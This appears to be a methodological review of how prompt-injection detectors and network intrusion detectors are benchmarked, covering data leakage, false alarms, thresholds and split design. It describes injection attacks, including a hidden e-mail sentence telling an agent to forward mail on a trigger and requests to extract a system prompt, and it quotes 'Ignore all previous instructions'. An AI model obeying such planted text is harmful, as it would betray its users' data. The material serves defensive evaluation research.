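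Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. BIPIA and AgentDojo rank 53 of them in the same order and 52 in opposite orders, which gives a tau of 0.01. Leaving out PIGuard raises tau only to 0.12, so that detector does not fully explain the low agreement. The two agent benchmarks rank 67 pairs in the same order and 38 in opposite orders, which gives a tau of 0.28.

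None of these values differs significantly from zero, but with fifteen detectors a tau must reach roughly 0.4 to be significant. The tau of 0.28 between the agent benchmarks is therefore compatible with a moderate real correlation. It would also rise to 0.46 without two of the detectors, Prismor, which does far worse on tau-bench than on AgentDojo, and Sheltron, which does far better.

Changing only the wording of the attacks has much less effect. The published detection rates on the AgentDojo set with three templates and the AgentDojo set with five other templates have a tau of 0.85. Both sets place their attacks in the same tool outputs, whereas AgentDojo, tau-bench and BIPIA differ in the surrounding text as well as the attacks.

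Horizon-Labs leads both agent benchmarks and comes third on BIPIA, while ProtectAI v2 is near the bottom on all three, so a buyer comparing the two would choose Horizon-Labs whichever test they used. The poor agreement between tests mostly hurts a buyer who picks a specialist, such as PIGuard or Prismor, based on the one test where it does well.

### What PIGuard's developers trained it on

PIGuard's BIPIA score has already influenced advice to practitioners. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) compared open detectors on BIPIA's e-mails and tables and found PIGuard effective, with an F1 score of 0.86 on e-mails and 0.91 on tables. The benign examples were ordinary chatbot prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, so the test did not measure how often PIGuard flags a clean e-mail or table. Two thirds of the items in the table test were attacks, so a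 detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.80. PIGuard's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about a quarter of the benign prompts.

The comparison also did not check what data PIGuard was trained on. *InjecGuard* (Li and Xiaogeng Liu, 2024) introduced the detector under its earlier name and listed its training sources, including 558 benign and 558 malicious inputs from BIPIA's training half. Zhuowen Liu searched the published training data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA text, ignoring case and spacing.

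| BIPIA material | Found in PIGuard's training data |
|---|---|
| Text attacks, training half | 65 of 75 |
| Code attacks, training half | 6 of 50 |
| Text and code attacks, test half | 0 of 125 |
| Clean e-mails | 31% |
| Clean programming answers | 22% |
| Clean tables | 0.3% |

PIGuard's developers followed BIPIA's own split, which is standard practice, so checking only for test attacks that had leaked into training would have revealed no problem. PIGuard catches 97.9% of injections when the test uses both halves and 95.1% when it uses only the test half. The same benchmark authors wrote the attacks in both halves, and the test inserts them into the same kinds of e-mail, table and code. The 95.1% therefore estimates performance on more BIPIA-like text, as a random split of BIPIA would.

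PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but in short prompts that pair each attack with a generic task, not in tool outputs. Liu put all 62 attacks into product names on tau-bench. With this new text around them, PIGuard had no visible advantage on the attacks from its training data. It caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained one of those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs that contained one of the other nine.

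This comparison is small and could miss a ten-point advantage for familiar attacks. Nine attacks account for roughly 90 of the 584 outputs, Liu gives no confidence interval, and those nine may be easier to detect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that overlap in attack strings explains a gap as large as the one between 95.1% and 2.1%.

The results for Horizon-Labs support the same interpretation. Its developers publish the script that assembles its training data, which includes five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched those datasets and found no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent instructions. Horizon-Labs still does best on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which, like its training data, place instructions inside structured tool output. PIGuard does best on BIPIA, which has the same form of input as PIGuard's training data. Liu concludes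 that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form.

The evidence for this is observational. Only these two detectors' developers publish enough to audit, and the search finds only verbatim copies. Sheltron was also trained on agent inputs, according to its documentation, yet it comes second on tau-bench and tenth on AgentDojo. The Prompt Guard 2 models do well on both benchmarks, though their developers don't mention training on agent data. PIGuard and Horizon-Labs also differ in context length. PIGuard reads only the first 512 tokens of an input and Horizon-Labs reads 2,048, so PIGuard cannot detect an attack near the end of a long output. Truncation can't explain most of PIGuard's misses, since PIGuard flags 73.1% of the injected outputs at its default threshold. Training one model twice on the same attacks, once as short prompts and once inside tool outputs, would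 test the effect of training format directly.

Developers can run a fuller audit than outsiders. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a scan that compared 736,803 texts in a detector's training corpus with every benchmark its developers scored it on, except one reserved set. On a Russian prompt-injection set, 27.1% of the items overlapped with the training data, including 200 verbatim matches, because the developers had trained on the set's source repository. The scan cannot detect items that match the training data only in translation.

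Researchers without access to a detector's training data sometimes infer memorization from a drop in its scores. *GuardNet* (2026), which promotes a competing detector, reports that ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and an F1 of zero on the newer JBB-Behaviors. The paper treats this as evidence of memorization. But JBB-Behaviors consists of harmful and harmless requests, and a detector built to find injected instructions could fail to separate them without having memorized anything.

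### False alarms counted in blocked tasks

In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns only "Password updated.", which PIGuard gives an attack score of 1.00. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any benign tool output in it, because the operator then either drops data from the task or stops the task to ask a person. The rates below are for clean outputs at each detector's default threshold.

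| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | tau-bench: outputs flagged | tau-bench: tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
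| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |

A task with several outputs gives the detector several chances to raise a false alarm, just as repeated tries give an attacker several chances to get through. AgentDojo tasks have about 3.5 outputs on average. If PIGuard flagged each output independently at its false-alarm rate of 29.5%, it would block 1 − 0.705^3.5, or about 71%, of tasks. The measured share is lower, at 59.8%, because tasks vary in length and false alarms tend to fall on the same tasks.

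The detectors' false-positive rankings are similar on the two agent benchmarks (tau = 0.67), unlike their detection rankings. A detector's false-positive rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to its rate on these benchmarks. For example, ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business e-mails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs.

A benchmark built to measure false alarms does not predict them either. Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore", and trained their detector to stop reacting to such words. It classified 87.3% of the prompts correctly, compared with 56.6% for ProtectAI v2. But on AgentDojo's clean outputs, the two detectors have almost the same false positive rate.

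Much of the problem comes from the formatting. When Liu removed the field names from the YAML outputs and kept only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate on the three-template set fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate at the default threshold barely changed. An operator could easily make the same change. At a strict threshold, however, it raised detection only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

An agent may still complete a task after a detector blocks some of the text it reads. For example, it might pay the bill without ever receiving "Password updated." *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured completed tasks directly, in AgentDojo runs under attack. Across four language models, agents with an injection detector completed 17% to 32% of tasks, against 29% to 70% for the same models with a defence that repeats the prompt. Correct detections also contribute to those losses, since dropping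 an injected e-mail removes its legitimate content too. In at least one AgentDojo task, the injection overwrites the bill that the user wants paid, so no defence could have saved the task.

### Instructions that the user did not give

Benchmarks disagree partly about what counts as an attack. BIPIA includes "task-irrelevant" injections, which ask the model to do something unrelated and harmless. Biswas left most of these out of his tests. Liu kept them and found that PIGuard caught 93%, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. PIGuard had an advantage because it was trained on examples that label such requests as attacks.

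Whether an instruction is malicious can depend on what the user wanted. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that existing detectors typically treat any input containing an instruction as malicious, and propose separating instructions that fit the user's task from those that conflict with it. To test whether knowing the task helps, Liu gave two general language models the user's request and each tool output, and asked them whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested.

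At a 1% false positive rate, Qwen2.5-7B caught 57.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on tau-bench. Llama-3.1-8B caught 55.3% and 78.3%. These are respectable results for models not trained to detect injections, although the best dedicated detectors do better with far fewer parameters. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo appeared, so its score there cannot come from memorizing the benchmark.

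On BIPIA, the Qwen model caught 61% to 69% of the code attacks but only 1% of the instructions to change the answer to the user's own question, for example by reversing the text. This may be because Liu asked the model about unrequested actions and tasks, and Liu tried no other wording. Sheltron can accept the user's request as a separate input, but supplying it lowered the detection rate on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0% and raised the default false positive rate on clean tau-bench outputs from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so its developers may not have trained it for that input.

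### Thresholds picked on the test set and attacks that never change

Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same benign items used in the evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. PIGuard, for example, gets a new threshold for each benchmark, whereas Biswas kept one threshold per detector throughout. An operator with a single threshold should expect a different false positive rate, a lower detection rate or both.

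The small number of distinct benign outputs in AgentDojo adds to the uncertainty. The Llama model's 55.3% has a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%, which Liu attributes to a few benign outputs with high scores. Liu computed the intervals by resampling outputs within each class. If the benign outputs are 195 distinct outputs repeated three times, this method treats the copies as independent and makes the intervals too narrow. Differences of a few points between detectors, such as Wolf Defender's 73.8% and Prismor's 72.2%, therefore mean little. The gap between either of them and PIGuard is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

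Both agent benchmarks are simulations, and Liu chose where to plant the tau-bench attacks. Attacks in product reviews might have favoured other detectors. Liu discloses using Claude, an AI assistant, to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. The code and the detectors' scores are public, so other researchers can check the results.

All the attacks are fixed texts from public benchmarks. Debenedetti and colleagues consider such tests unsatisfactory because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against a modified one. Unlike later retests of language-model defences, Liu did not run adaptive attacks, and therefore calls the detection figures upper bounds. They limit what a detector would catch if an attacker targeted it on the same tool outputs, but not what it might catch on other text. PIGuard, for example, caught 2.1% of attacks on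 AgentDojo and 52.7% on tau-bench. The false positive rates on clean outputs involve no attacker, and an operator can measure them before deployment by running a detector on the agent's own tool outputs.

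## Test sets rebuilt after a sampling fault was found

PIGuard's developers followed BIPIA's official split, but the resulting score was still little evidence of how PIGuard performs on other kinds of text. Other evaluators have found outright faults in their own test sets, such as attacks much shorter than the benign inputs, and have rebuilt the sets. Where they publish scores for both versions, the change ranges from nothing measurable to more than 18 points of F1. Most rebuilds also changed something besides the fault.

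### Attacks of 20 words against documents of 120

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, study injections that tell an agent to wait for a trigger instead of acting at once, as ordinary injections do. For example, a hidden sentence in an e-mail might tell the agent to forward the user's mail to the attacker as soon as the user says thanks. The researchers, at Tel Aviv University, also built DeFuse, a detector for such prompts, and compare it with existing detectors. This gives them an interest in its score, although they disclose the faults described here themselves.

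In an early version of the researchers' shared benchmark, each attack was a single sentence with a median length of about 20 words, while the benign inputs were whole documents with a median of about 120. A classifier could therefore separate the two almost perfectly by length. In the rebuilt version, they insert each attack sentence in the middle of a benign document and compare the result with untouched documents. The inserted sentence still adds about 20 words, but the documents range from chat instructions to Wikipedia articles, so word count alone should now be a weak sign of an attack.

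No score is reported for the faulty version. The closest pair of measured scores comes from a separate ten-fold test of DeFuse. Each fold split the attack components, such as sentence patterns, triggers and malicious requests, 70/30, then generated training attacks from the larger part and test attacks from the smaller. DeFuse had an AUC of 0.9999 on bare attack sentences and 0.9767 on attacks placed inside 100-word documents. With the threshold calibrated to flag 5% of benign inputs, it caught 88.0% of the embedded attacks.

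Length is only one possible reason for the drop, because the surrounding text also dilutes the attack and the researchers changed the scoring method. DeFuse scored each bare sentence whole, but for documents it scored overlapping windows of 15 words and kept the highest score. Szczepaniak and colleagues warn against using the AUC of 0.9999 as a deployment figure, because a value that close to 1 could come from either a detector that generalizes or one that uses a shortcut.

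They also suspected that the grammar of their attack templates might give the attacks away, so they wrote a second pool with more natural phrasing and repeated the ten folds. The table shows the averages for attacks inside documents.

| Measure | Original templates | Natural phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| Attacks caught at the calibrated threshold | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| Benign documents flagged at that threshold | 4.3% | 4.7% |
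| Attacks caught with no false positives | 55.8% | 35.2% |

The values in the first three rows barely change, so the original phrasing does not seem to have inflated them. The value in the last row falls by about 20 points, but its standard deviation across folds is too large to support a conclusion, at 23 points for the original templates and 28 for the new ones.

Controlling for length can also hide a real weakness. In another experiment, the researchers cut every document to 100 words and set DeFuse's threshold to flag 5% of Enron e-mails. At that threshold, it flagged 8.5% of benign Wikipedia articles and 5.5% of documents from GovReport, a collection of long government reports. When they left the documents at full length and calibrated the threshold in the same way, the rates were 46.0% and 83.9%, which are the relevant figures for an operator whose agent reads long reports. DeFuse flags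 a document if any of its windows scores above the threshold, so false alarms add up over windows as they did over tool outputs in Liu's test. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a document of about 2,000 words (402 windows) would be flagged 98% of the time.

### A perfect score on the developer's own benchmark

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a larger drop. The paper, by the developer of the open-source injection detector prompt-shield, adds new detectors to the tool's hand-written rules. One looks for a change of author within a document. It computes nine measures of style, such as average word length and the share of capital letters, for overlapping windows of 50 tokens, and flags the document if neighbouring windows differ too much. It ignores inputs shorter than 100 tokens. Adding it to the rules changed no result on five public datasets,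 where most inputs are shorter than that.

The style detector made a difference only on a set of 80 longer documents that Munirathinam generated knowing what the new detectors measure. Its 30 attacks included commands in capital letters amid calm business prose. The 30 attacks in the later set of 50 documents are polite requests in the same tone as the surrounding text. One asks for the system prompt so that an auditor can check it. The "alignment detector" in the table compares an input with known attack sentences while allowing for synonyms and inserted words.

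| System | First set: attacks caught | First set: F1 | Second set: attacks caught | Second set: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 24 of 30 | 0.889 | – | – |
| Rules and style detector | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | – | – |
| Rules, style and alignment detectors | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 22 of 30 | 0.815 |
| Style detector alone | – | – | 0 of 30 | 0.000 |

The closest like-for-like comparison is the combined system's fall from 1.000 to 0.815. Munirathinam presents the change as a collapse of the style detector from 1.000 to 0.000, but the 1.000 was measured with the style detector and the rules together, and the rules had already caught 24 of the 30 attacks.

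That fall still mixes two effects. The first set favoured the new detectors because their developer designed it around what they measure, and the second contains only camouflaged attacks, which would be harder to detect whoever wrote them. Munirathinam states that the second set was built without knowledge of the detectors' settings, but also that its attacks were meant to lack the capitalized style the style detector was tuned for. The same person wrote both sets, and a developer who knows a detector's weaknesses can also make a test too hard.

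Benchmarks written by other people give some indication of the source of the inflation. The rules alone caught 55%, 64% and 85% of the attacks in three academic collections that were not used to design them. They caught 80% on the first set, which is within that range, so the set does not look unusually easy for the rules. The added style detector had no comparable outside result.

A test with 50 documents can detect only large differences. The combined system caught 22 of 30 attacks, or 73%, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for a proportion in a small sample) of 56% to 86%. It also flagged two of the 20 benign documents, which is compatible with a false positive rate from 3% to 30%. Each type of attack had only six documents. The system caught one of the six attempts to extract the system prompt, which gives an interval of 3% to 56%. The style detector caught none of the 30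 attacks, a more informative result because its interval ends at 11%. The detector is clearly of little use on its own against attacks camouflaged in this way.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that false alarm rates similarly depended on who wrote the test. They built a benchmark for injection detectors and tested seven detectors on it, three of which they had trained themselves. They wrote 600 harmless prompts that resemble attacks and took another 872 on security-related topics from public collections. Adding similar hand-written prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the 600, but the rate on the 872 stayed far above their 10% target. Testing only on their own prompts would have made the problem look solved.

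### Relatives on both sides of the split

Suppose that 60% of the attacks in a test set have near copies in the training data. An invented detector catches 99% of those attacks and 70% of the others. Its reported detection rate is

0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 70% = 87.4%,

while its rate on attacks without a near copy is 70%. The 17.4-point difference is the share of copies multiplied by the gap between the two rates (0.6 × 29). A second detector that catches 90% of the copied attacks and 78% of the others would report 85.2%. It would rank below the first detector on the full set and above it, by eight points, on the clean part.

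An evaluator who can identify the copies can publish both rates without building a new test set. The 87.4% may be the right estimate for an operator whose attackers mostly reuse published prompts, if 60% is a realistic share of copies. The 70% is the relevant figure for new attacks, though attacks nobody copied may differ from popular ones in other ways.

Copies are easy to overlook when a generator or a language model produces the data. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers train small classifiers to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. They are testing their own classifiers as a cheaper replacement for large language models in that role. To make the corpus, they put 9,968 questions to as many as 16 language models under several attack techniques, which produced 563,216 prompt-response pairs. Each question therefore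 appears in more than 56 rows on average.

Under a random five-fold split, each row has a one-in-five chance of being in the test part. For a test row whose question appears 16 times, the probability that none of the other 15 rows is in training is 0.2^15, or about 3 in 100 billion. Practically every such question in the test part would therefore also be in training, and the classifier could learn which questions tend to produce harmful answers without learning to judge the answers. Jeon and colleagues avoid this by keeping all rows with the same question in the same fold.

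A group split prevents leakage only if it keeps all related examples together. Szczepaniak and colleagues wrote each attack in a conditional and an immediate form and kept both forms on the same side of the split. But their generator had reused the same malicious requests under different identifiers, so some requests still appeared in both the training and test data. They searched for requests that matched or contained one another and removed 131 conditional attacks, or 6.6%, from the test set. They could not fix the immediate attacks this way, because the 2,002 test rows contained only 927 distinct requests and every row overlapped with the training data, so they left these attacks out of their main detection results for retrained detectors.

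An appendix reports scores for three retrained detectors on the full test set, including the overlaps, while the main comparison uses only the cleaned conditional attacks. Based on the descriptions, the detectors appear to be the same in both. PIShield is a linear probe on a language model's activations.

| Retrained detector | AUC, full test set | AUC, cleaned conditional attacks |
|---|---|---|
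| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.9909 | 0.9903 |
| PIGuard | 0.9934 | 0.9935 |
| PIShield | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |

About 53% of the attacks in the full set overlap with the training data, close to the share in the invented example, yet removing them barely changes the results. The detectors may recognize unfamiliar requests just as well, or the "clean" attacks may still resemble the training attacks because they come from the same generator, with the same sentence patterns and triggers. DeFuse's results favour the second explanation. Its AUC was 0.9994 on the cleaned attacks and 0.9767 in the ten-fold test, where the patterns and triggers were also new. The training data and documents also differed between the two tests, so the new patterns and triggers may not account for the whole difference.

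Shire and Kim define their groups more broadly. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, reworded every benign prompt in their main corpus and generated many of the attacks as paraphrases. They split the 35,000 rows by group, keeping each source prompt on the same side as all its paraphrases and obfuscated versions. They then freeze the files and publish a SHA-256 checksum for each, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. Other researchers can use the checksums to confirm that they have the same split, but checksums do not protect against a fault already present when the files were frozen.

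A family-level split also leaves differences in style between the classes. GPT-4o-mini reworded all the benign prompts, while about half of the attacks come from public datasets, apparently in their original wording. A classifier might treat GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign that a prompt is harmless.

In the vendor's preprint on Gate AI, Goehausen and Sousa report a headline F1 of 97.4% from five-fold cross-validation that assigns individual rows at random. They also run grouped cross-validation and estimate leakage as the row-level F1 minus the grouped F1. An earlier revision grouped the rows without balancing the classes, so some folds could have a larger share of attacks than others, and the difference in F1 reflected that imbalance as well as leakage. The current version keeps the proportions of attacks and benign prompts similar across folds.

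The groups consist mainly of near copies found by comparing short runs of characters. The program lists every run of five characters in each prompt, then divides the number of runs that two prompts share by the number that occur in either. Prompts with a ratio of about 0.8 or more go into the same group. "Ignore all previous instructions" and "disregard every prior directive" share no five-character run, so their ratio is zero. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that the method misses heavy paraphrases, translations and encoded text. A small gap between the two F1 scores can therefore mean that few related prompts exist or that the program failed to find them.

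Another of their checks cannot reveal leakage. They shuffle the true labels, compare them with the detector's existing predictions, and take the chance-level result as evidence that the detector does not benefit from leaked rows. But randomly shuffled labels are unrelated to any fixed set of predictions, so the result would be at chance even if the detector had memorized the whole test set.

### A thousand items with the information of 95

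Relatives also cause trouble when they are all in the test set, where a correct group split puts them. Suppose that 1,000 test attacks come in 50 families of 20 paraphrases. If the detector catches one member of a family, it will probably catch the others, so the twentieth paraphrase adds little information. For families of equal size m whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ within each family, the number of independent items that would give the same precision is

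n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With n = 1,000, m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 10.5 and the effective sample size is about 95. If the detector catches 80% of the attacks, an evaluator who treats all 1,000 as independent will report a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 8. The effective sample size would fall from 1,000 at a correlation of zero to 50, the number of families, at a correlation of one.

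Unlike copies shared with the training data, related test items don't raise or lower the figure on average, but they make it less certain than it looks. Resampling whole families of related items instead of single items gives an interval that accounts for the correlation, so an evaluator doesn't have to guess it. The repeated AgentDojo outputs in Liu's test should also be resampled as groups.

Jeon and colleagues test their classifiers on 42,899 responses that come from only 1,400 source items. They gave each item to four language models with four attack techniques at two temperature settings (which control how random the output is), for 32 responses per item, less any failures. At a within-item correlation of 0.5, the set would carry about as much information as 2,700 independent responses. That is still a large test, but its labels also have a fault that a larger sample would not fix. Each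 response inherits the label of its source prompt, so a polite refusal of a harmful request counts as harmful, and a classifier that correctly recognizes the refusal as safe is marked wrong.

The loss of precision matters more in small sets. The 30 attacks in Munirathinam's second set come from eight templates, or just under four per template. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 13 independent attacks, and the interval around the combined system's 73% widens to roughly 46% to 90%.

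### Scoring the old set and the new one

An evaluator who retrains the classifier while rebuilding the test set can't tell which change affected the robustness figure. The first comparison should therefore use the same classifier, with identical weights and preprocessing, on both versions of the test set. Reporting the AUC alongside the results at the old threshold shows whether the classifier ranks the new inputs less accurately or only needs a different threshold.

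This works directly when the fault is in the test set itself, as with the difference in length. When the test set overlaps with the training data, the evaluator can delete the affected test items without changing the classifier, as Szczepaniak and colleagues did with the 131 conditional attacks. A new group split changes the training data, so it requires training a new classifier. The two passes in Goehausen and Sousa's comparison therefore use the same training method but different trained models.

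Retraining on sound data is still worthwhile as a second step. A classifier that learned only to measure length would drop to chance on the rebuilt set, but the same kind of model might do well there if it were retrained on data without the length difference. An operator can use the frozen classifier's score to judge how well the existing product works, while a developer can use the retrained score to judge whether the method can be saved.

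A frozen classifier may score lower on the rebuilt set because that set is harder. Moving an attack sentence into a document removes the length cue and also surrounds the attack with other text. An intermediate test set can separate these two effects. The AUCs below are invented.

| Attacks | Benign inputs | AUC of one frozen detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences of 20 words | Documents of 120 words | 0.999 |
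| Sentences of 20 words | Sentences of 20 words | 0.985 |
| Sentences inside documents | Documents of similar length | 0.960 |

Matching the lengths lowers this detector's score by 1.4 points, and burying the attacks lowers it by another 2.5. Anyone who saw only the first and last rows might blame the length fault for the full 3.9 points. A classifier that uses only word count is another easy check. Its AUC should be close to perfect on the old set and about 0.5 on a sound one. The same approach works for other suspected shortcuts, such as the share of capital letters in Munirathinam's first set.

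A rebuilt set can have problems of its own, so the evaluator should also break down the new results by source. After Szczepaniak and colleagues fully retrained Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard on their rebuilt data, the two detectors flagged 47.2% and 39.2% of benign Wikipedia documents, although their false positive rates over all sources were only 4.7% and 4.9%. The retrained PIShield probe flagged 0.3% of the Wikipedia documents. The researchers conclude that full retraining of the other two detectors produced a shortcut based on the source of the document, much like those Fomin found in pooled datasets.

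Truncation may have contributed. In this training, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard were trained on only the first 256 tokens of each input, and the Wikipedia articles in the researchers' full-length experiment have a median length of 979 words. In an article of that length, an attack inserted at the midpoint falls after the cut-off, so the detector would be trained on ordinary text labelled as an attack. However, PIShield's low rate is evidence against this explanation, because its probe was trained with the same limit.

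The problem did not show in the overall F1. After one pass through the training data, Prompt Guard 2 flagged no benign Wikipedia documents and had an F1 of 0.934. After three passes, it flagged almost half of them, yet its F1 was 0.941. A developer who chose the version with the higher F1 would have deployed the three-pass version.

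## Intrusion detectors under a random split, a time split and an unseen attack family

Examples of new ("zero-day") network attacks are scarce, so some researchers test intrusion detectors on altered copies of known attacks instead. Zaro (2026) planned to do the same in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, and held out whole attack families solely to check that the altered copies behaved like new attacks. They did not, so Zaro made the mismatch the subject of the study.

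### Network flows and a corrected dataset

The detectors in the study classify flows. A flow is the set of packets that two machines exchange, in both directions, between the same pair of addresses and ports using the same transport protocol. The program CICFlowMeter ends a flow when the connection closes or after 120 seconds, and converts it into about 80 numbers, such as its duration, the number of packets sent and their average size. The detectors do not use the contents of the packets.

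The flows come from the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, the institute recorded five days of traffic on a test network in July 2017. Software imitated the activity of 25 users, and the institute ran attacks at scheduled times from Tuesday to Friday. The attacks included password guessing, port scans, attacks on a web application, a botnet, and floods of requests to a server from one machine (denial of service, or DoS) or several (distributed denial of service, or DDoS).

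Many researchers accepted the dataset without checking it. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) showed that 25.9% of the dataset's flows were leftovers from other flows. A TCP connection closes only after both sides have sent a closing signal, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first one. The last few packets then became a separate flow with the same label, so a routine closing exchange could count as an attack. The dataset's makers had also labelled attacks by address and time alone, so many flows marked as attacks were failed connections that carried no data from the attacker. After the corrections, botnet flows fell from 1,956 to 738, and flows from cross-site scripting, a web attack, fell from 652 to 27.

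These faults had made some scores too low. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.60 on botnet flows in the original data and 0.99 in the corrected data. On the original data, it had learned to recognize failed connections instead of botnet traffic. Its overall accuracy was 0.99 on both versions, because benign flows and a few large attack classes dominate the average.

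In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found more errors in the attacks, features and labels, and released the recreated dataset that Zaro used. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* also describes faults in the labels and the packet capture. Relabelling cannot fix every problem. For example, the Hulk tool was supposed to keep the server's connections open, but the version used in 2017 signalled the server to close them, which made the attack ineffective. Hulk accounts for 92% of the DoS flows by Engelen and colleagues' counts.

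### The figures under each split

Zaro removed exact duplicates, which left about 1.7 million flows, and grouped the attacks into six families. Two of the four detectors are tree ensembles, a random forest with 100 trees and XGBoost with 300. XGBoost trains each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The other two detectors are small neural networks, a convolutional network (1D-CNN) and the FT-Transformer, which is designed for tabular data. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign flows and repeated the experiment five times with different random samples.

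The random split puts 70% of each family's flows in the training pool and 30% in the test pool. The time split puts the earliest 70% in training and the latest 30% in testing, for benign traffic as well as attacks. To measure detection of unseen families, Zaro left one attack family out of training at a time, as LODO does with datasets. The last column of the table averages the results over the six families. The "Altered attacks" column gives the lowest detection rate under several methods of modifying known attacks to evade the detector.

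| Detector | Split | Known attacks | Altered attacks | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Random | 100.0% | 99.8% | 76.2% |
| Random forest | Time | 99.5% | 98.5% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | Random | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| XGBoost | Time | 99.8% | 98.2% | 37.2% |
| 1D-CNN | Random | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| 1D-CNN | Time | 96.2% | 80.3% | 18.2% |
| FT-Transformer | Random | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

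For XGBoost, switching from the random split to the time split lowered detection of known attacks by 0.2 points, while leaving a family out of training lowered detection by almost 60 points. The 1D-CNN was more sensitive to the time split, losing 10.6 points on altered attacks, but it lost 74 points when the family was missing. The time split also raised the false positive rate from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, so an operator would get about 50% more false alarms. Zaro had no GPU available for the FT-Transformer under the time split.

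The near-perfect scores on known attacks are partly due to the random split. Flows from one attack session have almost identical statistics, and Zaro's split put some in the training set and others in the test set. Zaro therefore calls these figures ceilings and notes that a split by session has not yet been done.

### Some unseen families are easy and others almost invisible

The averages for unseen families combine very different results.

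| Family left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

All four detectors catch DDoS floods without having trained on them, probably because the training data contains similar DoS floods. When DDoS is in the training data and DoS is held out, only the tree ensembles still catch DoS attacks, while the neural networks miss about 96% of DoS flows. The results therefore depend heavily on how closely the held-out family resembles the remaining ones and on how the evaluator divides attacks into families.

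The averaging method also changes the result. The 40.2% for XGBoost weights each attack family equally, although the test has 5,000 DoS flows and only 32 web-attack flows. Weighting the families by their number of flows raises the figure to 70.0%. Equal weighting is more useful to an operator who wants to know how a detector would do on the next new kind of attack, since a new kind may well produce few flows.

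Even for one family, the result can depend on which flows were in the training sample. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans in two of the five runs and 23% to 26% in the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. Zaro draws no conclusions about the botnet and web-attack families individually because their test sets are so small.

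Reporting only AUC would hide most of the problem, because the few benign flows that score higher than the unseen attacks barely affect it. Averaged over unseen families, XGBoost has an AUC of 0.966 and the random forest 0.963, but XGBoost detects about half as many attacks as the random forest at the operating threshold.

Detectors that learn only from benign traffic did no better on average. An isolation forest, which flags flows that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 10.5% of the attacks. An autoencoder, which flags flows it reconstructs poorly, caught 4.6%. Many of the attacks are evidently less unusual than the most unusual benign flows.

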